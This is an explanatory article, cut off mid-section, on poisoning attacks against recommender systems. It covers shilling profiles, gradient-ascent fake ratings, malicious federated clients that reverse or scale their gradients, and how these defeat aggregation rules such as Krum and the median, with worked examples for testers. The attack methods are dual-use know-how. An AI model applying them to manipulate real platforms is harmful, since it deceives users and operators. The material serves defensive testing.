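# Gradient ascent poisoning by malicious clients in federated recommender systems

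## How a federated recommender is trained and what a malicious client can change

A recommender system predicts which items (films, products, songs) a user will want and shows each user a short list of them. A conventional recommender stores every user's clicks and purchases on a central server. A federated recommender leaves that record on the user's own phone or computer, and the devices train one model together by sending the server numerical updates instead of the record. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces this research from 2019 onwards and lists privacy law, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, among the motives for it.

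Training works by gradient descent. Each device computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits its data, and finds the change in the model that would lower it. In gradient ascent poisoning, a malicious client sends the opposite change, or one that raises some other quantity the attacker chooses. *Robust Federated Recommendation System* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes malicious clients that try to raise the loss while honest clients try to lower it. According to the paper, such attacks are easy to mount because an unscrupulous competitor needs little effort to create a small number of accounts.

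### Scores and the ranking loss

Most studies of these attacks use matrix factorisation, a model that learns a vector, called an embedding, for every user and every item. An item's score for a user is the dot product of their embeddings, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The system then recommends the K highest-scoring items among those the user has not yet interacted with.

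The data are usually implicit: a click or a purchase shows interest, but the absence of one may mean dislike or mere ignorance of the item. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, dealt with this by training on pairs. If a user has chosen item i and not item j, they assume that the user prefers i to j, and they infer nothing about two chosen items or two unchosen ones. The resulting loss, Bayesian Personalized Ranking or BPR, is for one pair

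L = −ln σ(u · v_i − u · v_j), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where u is the user embedding and v_i and v_j are the item embeddings. When the two scores are equal the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen item leads by 2 and climbs to 2.13 when it trails by 2.

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let s = σ(u · v_j − u · v_i), a number between 0 and 1 that is large when the model ranks the unchosen item above the chosen one. The gradient is −s·u for the chosen item, +s·u for the unchosen item, and −s·(v_i − v_j) for the user embedding. Descent moves against the gradient, so it pulls the chosen item towards the user and pushes the unchosen item away.

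Some systems score items with a neural network instead of a dot product, and their clients also train the network's weights together. In *FedRecAttack*, Rong, Ye and colleagues (2022) remark that poisoning those weights may be simpler and more effective than poisoning item embeddings. They do not pursue this because it does not apply to matrix factorisation, which has no such weights.

### One training round

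A client is one user's device or account. At the start of a round the server sends the current item embeddings to the clients, either to all of them or to a random batch. Each client pairs its chosen items with random unchosen ones, computes the loss and takes the gradients. It moves its user embedding a small step against the gradient and keeps the result to itself. The item gradients go back to the server, which adds them up for each item and takes a step against the sum:

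v ← v − η Σ g,

where η is the learning rate and g stands for the gradients that the clients sent for that item.

In this example, three items have embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.5, 0.5), the learning rate is 0.1, and three clients have one pair each.

| Client | User embedding | Chosen / unchosen | Score gap | s | Gradient for chosen item | Gradient for unchosen item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
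| 1 | (1, 0) | A / B | 1 | 0.269 | (−0.269, 0) | (0.269, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | B / C | 0.5 | 0.378 | (0, −0.378) | (0, 0.378) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | A / B | 0 | 0.5 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The server receives only the last two columns, each gradient with the name of its item. It adds and subtracts:

| Item | Before | Sum of gradients | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (−0.769, −0.5) | (1.077, 0.050) |
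| B | (0, 1) | (0.769, 0.122) | (−0.077, 0.988) |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.378) | (0.5, 0.462) |

The user embeddings have moved to (1.027, −0.027), (−0.019, 1.019) and (1.05, 0.95). The shared loss, which is the sum of the clients' losses, has dropped from 1.480 to 1.263. Client 3 began the round with a score of 1 for every item. It now scores A at 1.18, C at 0.96 and B at 0.86, so A, the item its user chose, ranks first.

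Only client 2 sent an update for item C. This is normal in real data. The Steam games dataset that Rong and colleagues use has 5,134 items and an average of 31 interactions per user, so a client that samples one unchosen item for each chosen one sends updates for about 62 items, little more than 1% of the catalogue. The server therefore combines updates from only a few clients for each item (sparse aggregation), which strongly affects its ability to outvote false updates.

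Systems differ in how they combine client updates. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*, sum the updates from all clients. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PipAttack*, average them over a random batch of users each round, 10% of users in their film data and 5% in their Amazon data. Mi and colleagues give the common weighted version, which weights each update in proportion to the size of the client's local dataset. A dishonest client can also misstate that size. The survey describes an attack, UA-FedRec, in which malicious clients inflate their interaction counts to gain weight.

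### What each side knows

A client that the server selects receives the embeddings of all items, including those its user has never interacted with. It does not receive other users' embeddings, interaction data or individual gradients. If it takes part in two successive rounds, it can subtract the first set of item embeddings from the second to get the net change in each one, but it cannot tell which clients caused the change.

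The server must act on updates without seeing the data that produced them. Suppose client 3 flips the signs of its upload and sends (0.5, 0.5) for A and (−0.5, −0.5) for B. An honest client with the same embedding that had chosen B and passed over A would have sent the same values. The server could tell the two cases apart only from the interaction history, which federated training is designed to keep on the device.

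Even an honest upload does not show which item the user chose. Client 1's gradients would be identical if its embedding were (−1, 0) and it had chosen B over A. Rong and colleagues likewise state that the server can find out which items a client used in training but not which of them the user had chosen. Clients in their system also add random noise to what they send, which makes it harder to infer the data behind an update. Mi and colleagues warn, however, that the set of items in an update can reveal patterns of behaviour, and that with explicit ratings the size of a gradient can reveal whether a rating was high or low.

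The server can still check how many items an update touches, how long its vectors are, and how it compares with other clients' updates. Rong and colleagues put limits of this kind on their own attacker. By default, each malicious client can touch at most 60 items, and each item's gradient can have a length of at most 1. Client 3's flipped upload would pass, since it touches two items with vectors of length 0.71.

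### The vocabulary of attacks

A benign client computes its update honestly from its own data, while a Byzantine client may send any update. The term "Byzantine" entered machine learning through work on distributed training in which some computers are faulty or hostile. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) studies how a central server can keep lowering the loss when a given number of its workers are Byzantine, and *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) allows the false messages to vary across machines and iterations. A Byzantine client can also behave normally some of the time. In the PipAttack experiments, the malicious clients train normally for several epochs before they attack.

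The term specifies what a client may send, but not what it knows. Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume the worst case by default, in which the attackers know every benign gradient and act together. Few real attackers could do that, so results under this assumption are best read as an upper limit on the damage.

An attacker can gain control of clients by registering new accounts, known as fake users, or by taking over the accounts or devices of real users. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users*, consider fake users more practical, because one device can impersonate many of them and the attacker does not have to hack or bribe anyone. *XFED* (2026), a paper on federated classifiers, argues instead that malware on real devices is the more realistic way to reach a large share of clients, and estimates that a successful attack typically needs around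 20% of them. The disagreement is partly due to the setting. Fake users are easy to create on a shop or streaming service that lets anyone open an account, but not on a system that ties each client to a verified customer or a physical device. The two kinds of client also give a defender different evidence, because only a hijacked account has a genuine history. The malicious fraction, the share of all clients under the attacker's control, counts both kinds.

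Data poisoning means supplying false interactions or ratings, from which the training software computes the update as usual. Model poisoning means supplying false gradients or parameters directly. It is the stronger attack because it avoids the limits that the software places on what a client can send. In the dot-product model, a client that runs the standard software on invented data can send only multiples of its own user embedding, and the vector for a single pair is always shorter than that embedding.

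*FedAttack* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lies on the border between the two. The malicious client labels the items closest to its user embedding as unchosen and the most distant items as chosen, then correctly computes the gradient from these false labels. To pick the items, it needs the model's current embeddings, which an ordinary fake reviewer would not have, but every vector it sends is one that some conceivable user might have produced.

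A targeted attack promotes or demotes items the attacker has picked, and the motive is usually money. An untargeted attack makes recommendations worse overall, and Wu and colleagues suggest cut-throat competition between companies as a motive.

### Exposure rate and hit ratio

The exposure rate at K (ER@K) measures how widely a targeted attack's target item appears in recommendations. Among benign users who have not already interacted with the item, it is the share whose top K recommendations include it. Users who have interacted with the item are excluded because the system would not recommend it to them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 benign users have already interacted with the target. If it appears in the top ten for 190 of the other 950, ER@10 is 0.20. When there are several targets, Rong and colleagues take the targets each user has not interacted with, compute the fraction that appear in that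 user's top K, and average over users.

The hit ratio at K (HR@K) measures accuracy. The experimenter removes one real interaction from each user's history before training and afterwards calculates the fraction of users whose top K recommendations include the removed item. If 600 of the 1,000 users have the removed item in their top 10, HR@10 is 0.60.

HR@K measures different things in different papers. In *PipAttack*, it measures the recommender's accuracy. Yin and colleagues use the same name for an exposure rate, the share of users without the target item who now receive it as a recommendation, so an HR@K of 0.7 in their paper means that the attack succeeded, not that the recommender is accurate.

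### Two quantities to climb

The server subtracts whatever it receives, so a malicious client can raise a quantity by sending the negative of that quantity's gradient. The attack's effect depends on which quantity the client picks.

A malicious client may try to increase the shared loss. It can compute only its own term of that loss exactly, so it sends the gradient an honest client would send, with the sign reversed. This lowers the scores of items the client's user chose and raises the scores of items the user passed over. These items vary from client to client, so the attack worsens recommendations for everyone and doesn't promote any particular item, except by accident.

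A malicious client may instead pick a promotion objective, a quantity that grows as one target item climbs in users' rankings. The simplest is the target's score. Suppose client 3 adds to its honest upload a gradient of (−0.5, −0.5) for item C, which is not in its own pair. C ends the round 0.05 further along both axes than it otherwise would, which raises its score by 0.05 for clients 1 and 2 and by 0.1 for client 3. The reversed upload contains no gradient for C. A chosen item's exposure rate is therefore the wrong measure for a test of gradient reversal, and a stable hit ratio is not evidence that nobody is promoting an item.

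## Deciding what the attacker knows: fake-user attacks before federated training

To push an item to many users, an attacker needs some idea of what those users like. An attacker who has read every rating can target them far better than one with a handful of new accounts. Anyone testing a recommender must therefore first decide what the simulated attacker knows and can do. Researchers studied this choice on centralised recommenders, where the attacker can only register fake users and enter false ratings or clicks.

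### Hand-made profiles

The oldest of these attacks are called shilling, after shills who pose as satisfied customers. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) distinguish attacks that push an item, attacks that "nuke" an item so that fewer users see it, and attacks that damage the whole system so that users stop trusting it.

According to *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025), a fake user's profile has up to four parts: the target item, selected items that the attacker picks for a purpose, filler items that make the profile look ordinary, and the remaining items, which the fake user does not rate. *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) describes the usual ways to build such a profile. A random attack has no selected items and draws its filler ratings around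 the mean of all ratings in the system, while an average attack draws each filler rating around that item's mean. A bandwagon attack adds popular items and gives them the top rating. A disguised form of the average attack takes its fillers only from the most popular items.

The table shows one invented profile of each kind. The seven films belong to a larger catalogue with an overall mean rating of 3.6, and T is the film the attacker wants to push. A dash means the fake user does not rate the film.

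| Film | Real ratings | Mean | Random | Average | Bandwagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (popular) | 2,000 | 4.4 | – | – | 5 |
| 2 (popular) | 1,500 | 4.1 | – | – | 5 |
| 3 (filler) | 90 | 3.2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 (filler) | 60 | 2.1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 (filler) | 40 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 20 | 2.9 | – | – | – |
| T (target) | 15 | 2.8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fillers matter because many early recommenders predicted a user's rating from those of similar users. The user-based system that Lam and Riedl attacked starts from the user's own average and adds the weighted mean of the neighbours' deviations from their averages. If a user's average is 3.6 and her only neighbour who rated T gave it one point below his own average, the prediction is 2.6. Suppose an attacker then adds two fake users with the profile in the "Average" column, each as similar to her as the real neighbour. They gave T a 5 against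 an average of 3.5, a deviation of +1.5, so the prediction becomes 3.6 + (−1 + 1.5 + 1.5) / 3 = 4.27.

Practical systems give less weight to the similarity between two users who have rated few of the same items. Lam and Riedl therefore had every fake user rate all 3,404 films in the catalogue, and they did not try to conceal the attack. They added between 25 and 100 fake users to 7,463 real ones from the film site MovieLens and tried to promote 22 films. With 100 fake users, 1.3% of all accounts, the average attack raised the predicted ratings of these films by 1.30 points on the five-point scale, and the random attack raised them by 0.83. The average attack also raised the mean number of target films in a user's top 40 from 0.57 to about eleven.

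An item-based recommender, which compares items instead of users, was much harder to manipulate. The same average attack raised its predictions by 0.47 points and roughly doubled the targets' presence in the top 40, from a base of 0.24. When 100 random-attack users gave the targets the lowest rating, the item-based system recommended them more than three times as often, which Lam and Riedl could not explain. This result is a good reason to measure an attack's effect on the recommendation lists instead of inferring it from the attacker's intention.

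None of these attacks raised the mean absolute error, then the usual measure of accuracy, by more than 0.023 points. An operator who monitored only accuracy would probably have missed a push attack that filled a quarter of each user's list.

A system that resists one kind of fake profile may not resist others. Item-based systems had appeared strong, but *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (Mobasher et al., 2007) simulated several new kinds of profile and found both user-based and item-based algorithms highly vulnerable to particular ones. It also found that hybrid algorithms might be more robust.

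All these attacks require little knowledge. The random attack requires the overall mean and spread of the ratings, which an attacker can estimate from a small sample. The average attack requires each item's mean rating, which MovieLens and the Internet Movie Database displayed publicly. The bandwagon attack requires knowing only a few popular items. Attackers need even less knowledge when the data is implicit, because a profile is then only a list of clicked items. There are no rating values to choose, so the random and average attacks are the same.

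### Optimising the ratings by gradient ascent

Hand-made profiles are designed without considering how the recommender learns. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) instead computed the fake ratings that would best serve the attacker's goal against matrix factorisation. They assume the attacker knows every real rating, the learning algorithm and its settings. They justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that designers should assume the opponent knows the system, and present their results as a worst case.

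The attacker may add a fixed number of fake users, each of whom rates at most B items with values between −Λ and Λ. Let M be the real ratings and X the fake ones. The attacker faces one optimisation problem inside another:

choose X to maximise R(Θ(X)), where Θ(X) = the embeddings that minimise the training loss on M and X together.

The inner problem is the operator's ordinary training. The outer problem is the attacker's, and R measures the attacker's goal. For an untargeted attack, Li and colleagues define R as the sum of squared differences between the poisoned and clean models' predictions over all user-item pairs without a rating. For a targeted attack, R is the sum of the target's predicted ratings over all real users, multiplied by a weight that is positive for a push and negative for a nuke. The attacker can also combine the two objectives. In what they call a "light trace" attack,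 a negative weight on the untargeted part lets the attacker raise the target's predicted ratings while disturbing other predictions as little as possible.

Their main method is projected gradient ascent:

1. Give each fake user B random items with random ratings.
2. Train the recommender on the real and fake ratings together.
3. Compute the gradient of R with respect to every fake rating.
4. Move the ratings a step along the gradient, and cut back any that leave the permitted range (the projection).
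5. Return to step 2 until the ratings settle.

Step 3 is the hard one, because a fake rating affects R only through the training that follows it. Li and colleagues use the fact that the training loss has zero gradient at its minimum. If the user embeddings stay fixed, this condition determines the embedding of item j:

v_j = (λI + Σ u_i u_iᵀ)⁻¹ Σ r_ij u_i,

where both sums run over everyone who rated the item, real or fake, r_ij is user i's rating, I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of the penalty on large embeddings. If fake user f raises the rating by one point, v_j moves by (λI + Σ u_i u_iᵀ)⁻¹ u_f. The result is an approximation, since the real users' embeddings would also shift in response.

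Suppose embeddings are one-dimensional, and λ and every user embedding equal 1. If four real users and one fake user have rated an item, adding one point to the fake user's rating raises the item's predicted rating by 1/6, or about 0.17, for everybody. With 400 real ratings, the rise is 1/402, or about 0.0025. An item that few people have rated is therefore far easier to push.

To complete the gradient for a push, the attacker multiplies this movement by the effect of v_j on R. That effect is the sum of all real users' embeddings times the weight, and the sum gives the overall direction of those embeddings. An attacker who has all the ratings can compute it by training a copy of the model.

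The ascent has a visible flaw. Its fake users rate items picked at random, whereas real users flock to the popular ones. Li and colleagues therefore designed a second version that draws the fake ratings from a probability distribution proportional to

exp(−Σ (x_ij − ξ_j)² / (2σ_j²) + βR),

where x_ij is fake user i's rating of item j, and ξ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of normal users' ratings for that item. The first term favours ratings that resemble normal ones, the second favours ratings that serve the attack, and β sets the balance. To sample from this distribution they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent on the exponent with random noise added at each step. At the end, each fake user keeps the B ratings furthest from zero.

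They tested both versions on MovieLens data with 20 million ratings by 138,000 users. In the untargeted test, plain ascent changed the predictions most and the imitating version slightly less, but both changed them more than fake users with random items and ratings did. Both were also better than random profiles at moving the rating of a chosen film. The pattern was similar for a second learning algorithm, nuclear norm minimisation, on a smaller set of 1,000 users and 1,700 films. The error in these tests is the distance from the clean model's predictions, not from users' true ratings, so it measures how much the attack changed the model but not how much worse the model became.

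Li and colleagues tested for detectability by using a t-test to compare the items that fake and normal users had rated. The test detected the plain ascent (p < 0.05) but not the imitating version, whose p-value was about 0.7 at β = 0.6. This is limited evidence of stealth, because a high p-value means only that this test found no difference, and they had chosen β by watching the same p-value. A detector that used other features, such as the correlations between ratings that they suggest monitoring, might do better.

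The attacker runs gradient ascent on their own computer to adjust the fake users' ratings. The operator receives the finished profiles once and trains on them with ordinary gradient descent.

### Attacks on other recommenders

The same approach soon spread to systems that do not use matrix factorisation. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked "people who viewed this also viewed" lists. Such a system counts how often the same person visits two items and divides the count by a function of the items' popularity. The attacker's scripts visit the target together with anchor items, so that the target enters the anchors' lists. Choosing the anchors and the number of false visits for each is a linear optimisation problem. The attacker's knowledge ranges from the full table of visit counts to only the recommendation lists that anyone can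 see. In a rare test on a live service, one ordinary computer promoted 20 YouTube videos within three weeks, and each appeared in the lists of more than 200 other videos on average.

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, attacked a recommender that links users to the items they have rated and follows a random walk along the links. At each step, the walk returns to the user with a fixed restart probability, and the system recommends the items where the walk spends most time. With fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, the attack multiplied the number of users who saw an unpopular item in their top ten by about 580. The multiple is this large because almost no users saw the item before the attack. In a comparison with Yang and colleagues' attack on an unpopular item, the exposure rate was 0.4% against 0.0%. The attack still raised exposure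 when the attacker did not know the restart probability, and its fake profiles also worked against a matrix factorisation system. A trained classifier missed between 20% and 50% of the fake users.

Retraining the model for every small change to a profile takes a lot of computation. Influence functions avoid full retraining by estimating how a trained model would respond to a change in its data. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) applies them to matrix factorisation and reports better results than earlier attacks. The paper claims to present the first data poisoning attack on top-N recommendation with matrix factorisation. Li and colleagues' earlier work does not contradict this claim, because it targeted predicted ratings rather than places in the list.

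Neural networks can also generate whole profiles, as in Christakopoulou and Banerjee's 2019 work. Other groups trained one network to generate fake profiles and a second to distinguish them from real ones. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020) found that fake users whose clicks looked almost normal could still form clusters in the embedding space of some models. A defender who has identified a few of these users can look for others among their neighbours.

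### Fewer accounts and less knowledge

Two objections to this research are that real attackers rarely have the complete data and that a fake population of 1% means 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both with an attacker who has part of the data, does not know the victim's model and controls at most 0.1% of the user base. The attacker trains a substitute model on the available data and looks for a trigger item that is easy to promote to the intended audience. The fake users then interact with both the trigger and the target item so that the recommender learns to associate them, and the attacker optimises the rest of each fake profile.

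On Amazon book data with ten fake users, the target item appeared in the top 20 for 1.14% of the intended audience, while the attack from *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks* reached nobody. With five fake users, the figure was 0.38%. These percentages are small, and 1.14% may be only twelve people, since all the figures for this group are multiples of 0.0952%, as they would be for an audience of 1,050. This audience consisted of users with similar tastes. For a random third of all users, the rate fell to 0.40%.

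The MovieLens results call for more caution. With a single fake user, exposure under matrix factorisation rose from 5.82% to 6.20%, an apparent gain of 0.38 points. But the clean model's exposure rate differs by more than that, 0.47 points, between the two halves of the experiment, even though neither clean run contains fake users.

Mao and colleagues' detection results are also easy to misread. They report the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake user as more suspicious than a random real one. Random guessing gives 0.5. An existing detector scored at most 0.22, so the attack evaded it as used, but a defender who reversed its ranking would get at least 0.78. Their own simpler detector, which looks at pairs of items that occur together, scored 0.72 when every fake user had both the trigger and the target. Its score fell to 0.61 when only 30% of them had both, but this also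 reduced exposure by almost half.

An attack that relies on a substitute model succeeds only if its profiles also work against the real one. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) addresses this transfer problem for implicit data. The 2025 work on simulated users deals with the attacker's limited knowledge differently, by having a language model play the fake customers.

The attacks differ more in what they assume than in what they send:

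| Attack | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|
| Random profiles | Overall mean and spread of ratings |
| Average profiles | Mean rating of each item |
| Bandwagon profiles | A few popular items |
| Li and colleagues | All ratings, the algorithm and its settings |
| Yang and colleagues, weakest attacker | Public recommendation lists |
| Fang and colleagues, strongest attacker | The algorithm and its restart probability |
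| Mao and colleagues | Part of the data, but not the model |

*Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that in the usual "white-box" setting, the attacker knows the model's structure, its parameters and all the interaction data. A federated study may use the term to mean something quite different, so a tester should ask exactly what the attacker knows.

### What federation takes away and what it gives

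Federated training removes the main input to Li and colleagues' attack, the rating matrix. Nobody holds the whole matrix, not even the server, so an outsider cannot steal it and train a copy of the model on it. The attacker also cannot get the sum of user embeddings, which showed where users lie in the embedding space. Some information may still be available elsewhere. Users publish reviews, shops display best-seller lists, and Mao and colleagues point out that Amazon and Steam have released large datasets.

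In return, the attacker gains a place inside the training process.

| | Fake user of a centralised system | Malicious federated client |
|---|---|---|
| Other users' interactions | Sometimes public or leaked | Stay on their devices |
| Item popularity | Often on display | On display, or inferred from the model |
| Item embeddings | Hidden, approximated with a substitute | Delivered whenever the server selects the client |
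| Other users' embeddings | Hidden, but computable from the full data | Hidden |
| What the attacker submits | Ratings or clicks | Any gradients it likes |
| Feedback | Recommendations after the next retraining | Updated item embeddings during training |

The attacks in the last two rows avoid the nested optimization problem that Li and colleagues faced, in which they had to predict how training would respond to every false rating. A malicious client receives the target item's current embedding, chooses where to move it, and sends a gradient that pushes it in that direction. When the server next selects the client, the client can measure how far the embedding has moved and adjust its next gradient. Honest clients' updates may have moved the embedding back in the meantime, so one malicious update is seldom enough.

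The malicious client lacks a good direction for its updates because it cannot see the users it wants to reach. PipAttack and PoisonFRS, for example, use popular items as a stand-in for those users.

A fake user can still give a shilling profile to the standard federated software. In the example with items A, B and C, if a fake user with client 3's embedding, (1, 1), falsely claims to have chosen C over B, the software sends (−0.5, −0.5) for C, the same gradient that promoted C earlier. But the gradient shrinks as C's score rises relative to B's. Once C leads B by 2 in this user's scores, s is 0.12 and the gradient is only (−0.12, −0.12). A client that writes its own gradients can keep sending (−0.5, −0.5), or a larger gradient in any direction. Federated experiments have also found attacks with false data much weaker than attacks with false gradients.

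A sensible test starts with an attacker who knows only what every selected client receives. The tester can then add knowledge of item popularity, a sample of other users' interactions and finally those users' embeddings or gradients. Holding up against the last of these attackers is strong evidence for a defence.

### Registered and hijacked accounts

The attacker's knowledge also depends on how it obtained its clients. A newly registered account gives the attacker no real user embedding, but fifty hijacked accounts provide fifty, a rough sample of the user population that federated training was meant to hide.

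Opening fake accounts takes effort. Lam and Riedl point to puzzles that block automated sign-ups, and Mao and colleagues to limits on registrations from one device or internet address. Yang and colleagues describe a method from earlier work in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send false requests, adding entries to that person's own history. This method needs no new or stolen accounts, but they consider it hard to carry out on a large scale.

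The percentage of malicious users can also have a different denominator for the two kinds of client. Fang and colleagues and Mao and colleagues count fake users as a percentage of real ones. By that count, adding 200 fake accounts to 1,000 real users gives 20%, although the fake accounts make up only 16.7% of all clients. If the attacker instead takes over 200 of the 1,000 real accounts, 20% of all clients are malicious and only 800 are honest. Two experiments with 200 attackers can therefore both report "20% malicious users" when one has 1,000 honest clients and the other has 800.

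## The simplest test attack: clients that reverse their gradients

In gradient reversal, a client sends the negative of its honest gradient g. The attack requires no knowledge of other users, and it is a good first test of a federated recommender because it takes about one extra line of code. An attacker can also scale the reversed gradient by a factor s, sending −s·g in place of g. In this section, w is the weight σ(u · v_j − u · v_i) in the BPR gradient.

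### From distributed training to recommenders

Like the term "Byzantine", the idea comes from work on distributed training, where the computers that send gradients are called workers. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* proves that if the server takes a weighted sum of the updates, one Byzantine worker that knows the other updates can make the result equal any vector by cancelling the honest contributions and adding the target vector. For example, if 99 workers send g and the server takes the mean, a hundredth worker can turn the mean into −g by sending −199g.

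The published version of that work, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), proposed Krum, a rule that returns the single update closest to its nearest neighbours. They tested it against an attacker who "proposes the opposite vector, scaled to a large length". Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) quote this description in *Fall of Empires* and show that Krum, which withstood long reversed vectors, can fail against short ones.

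Chen and colleagues tested gradient reversal on a federated recommender in 2020. Their Byzantine clients, which made up 20%, 30% or 40% of all clients, computed g from their own data and then used −g, so s was 1. Clients that instead added random noise to their parameters unsurprisingly did little harm. Independent noise from many clients largely cancels in an average, while reversed gradients tend to point the same way.

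Chen and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues for the statement that Byzantine clients perform gradient ascent while benign clients perform descent, and Blanchard and colleagues for the attack used in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Both cited papers study distributed training in general, and Xie and colleagues tested an image classifier, so the evidence about recommenders is Chen and colleagues' own.

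### The effect on an average

Suppose n honest clients all send g and f malicious clients all send −s·g. The mean is

(n·g − f·s·g) / (n + f) = g · (n − sf) / (n + f).

With 90 honest and 10 malicious clients, the mean gradient at s = 1 is 0.8g. The model still learns, but more slowly, and the operator could compensate by raising the learning rate by a quarter. At s = 9 the two groups' gradients cancel and learning stops. Above 9 the mean reverses direction, and at s = 19 it is −g, so the model climbs the loss as fast as it would have descended without the attack.

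| Malicious fraction | Share of g left at s = 1 | Value of s that stops learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 99 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 19 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 4 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 1.5 |

If a tester reverses the gradients of 1% of clients at s = 1 and sees no damage, they have therefore learned almost nothing about the system's robustness. The three fractions Chen and colleagues chose are high enough for unscaled reversal to matter. Their clients train with Adam, an optimiser that carries over gradients from earlier rounds, so the table is only a rough guide to their experiments.

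A server can limit s by shortening any update that exceeds a maximum length. If the limit were exactly the length of g, the attacker would need to control half of all clients to stop learning. But honest gradients vary in length, so a practical limit has to be looser. In BPR, the gradient for an item in a single pair has length w·|u|. Once the model scores a client's chosen item 2 points above the unchosen one, w is 0.12, and the client can multiply its gradient by 8.4 without exceeding |u|, the upper bound for a single pair. If all 100 clients were at this stage and 10 of them reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 8.4, the average update would be only 0.06g.

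### When honest gradients differ

Real clients do not all send the same g. In the example with items A, B and C, suppose client 3, whose user chose A over B, reverses its gradient at s = 1. The reversal harms client 1 and helps client 2.

| Client | Pair | Score gap before the round | After an honest round | After client 3 reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A over B | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| 2 | B over C | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

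Client 3 pushes A down and B up. Client 1 has the same taste as client 3 and loses almost all the benefit of the round. Client 2 likes B, so it gets a better model than it would have if client 3 had been honest. Reversal harms users on the whole because a typical client's preferences overlap with those of other clients.

Xie and colleagues give a condition for deciding whether a round helps overall. Let ∇F be the true gradient and a the vector that the server computes from all the updates. The condition is

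⟨∇F, a⟩ ≥ 0,

where the brackets denote the inner product, another name for the dot product. A small step against a changes the loss by about −η⟨∇F, a⟩, so the loss rises if the inner product is negative.

In the example, the summed item gradients of clients 1 and 2 serve as the true gradient. Its inner product with the sum of all submitted gradients is 0.43 without client 3, 0.51 if client 3 is honest, and 0.35 if client 3 reverses its gradient. Even with the reversal, the two honest clients' joint loss falls, although client 1's own loss barely does. Client 3 would need an s above about 5.4 to make the joint loss rise.

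The difference between clients matters most late in training. By then the honest gradients nearly cancel, because users who want an item scored higher balance those who want it scored lower, but each client's own gradient can still be large. Reversal at this stage slows the model down and also makes it settle away from the honest optimum, because the server is in effect minimising the honest clients' loss minus s times the malicious clients' loss.

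When data is sparse, few clients update a given item, and the attack's effect on that item depends on the malicious fraction among them. If three clients compute gradients of similar size and direction for an item and two reverse theirs, s = 1 is enough to move the item the wrong way, even if only 10% of all clients are malicious. Spattack (Zhang et al., 2025) exploits this weakness.

### Small reversed updates and robust rules

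Many servers replace the mean with a rule that resists outliers. According to Xie and colleagues, the proofs for most such rules guarantee only that the result stays within some distance of the honest mean. This guarantee is weak late in training, when the honest mean may be smaller than that distance. For example, if the honest mean is 0.1 and the rule keeps the result within 0.3 of it, the result may be −0.2, which has the wrong sign.

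They show how Krum can fail with nine workers and a single parameter. Six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, whose mean is 0.217, and three Byzantine workers each send −0.1. For comparison, the table also includes two false updates of larger magnitude and two other aggregation rules.

| Each Byzantine worker sends | s | Mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.1 |
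| −0.217 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.217 |
| −2 | 9.2 | −0.52 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Krum scores each update by its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest score. Each false update has two identical copies at distance zero, and when it is small, the lowest honest values are also close. At −0.1, a false update scores 0.0244 and the best honest update scores 0.0304, so Krum selects the false one, while the plain mean keeps the right sign. At −2, the honest values are too far away from the false updates, so Krum selects an honest update, while the mean is badly wrong. No single value of s is the worst for every rule, so a tester should try several, including values below 1.

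The median has a different weakness. If the honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and the false values are −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.1. The false values take the bottom two places, so the median falls on the lowest honest value. They need to be below all the honest values, but how far below doesn't matter.

Xie and colleagues tested both weaknesses on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, using 25 workers and a small neural network. After some training, they replaced 12 workers with Byzantine ones when the server used the median, or 11 when it used Krum. Every Byzantine worker sent −ε times the mean of the remaining honest gradients, so ε corresponds to s. They repeated each experiment ten times.

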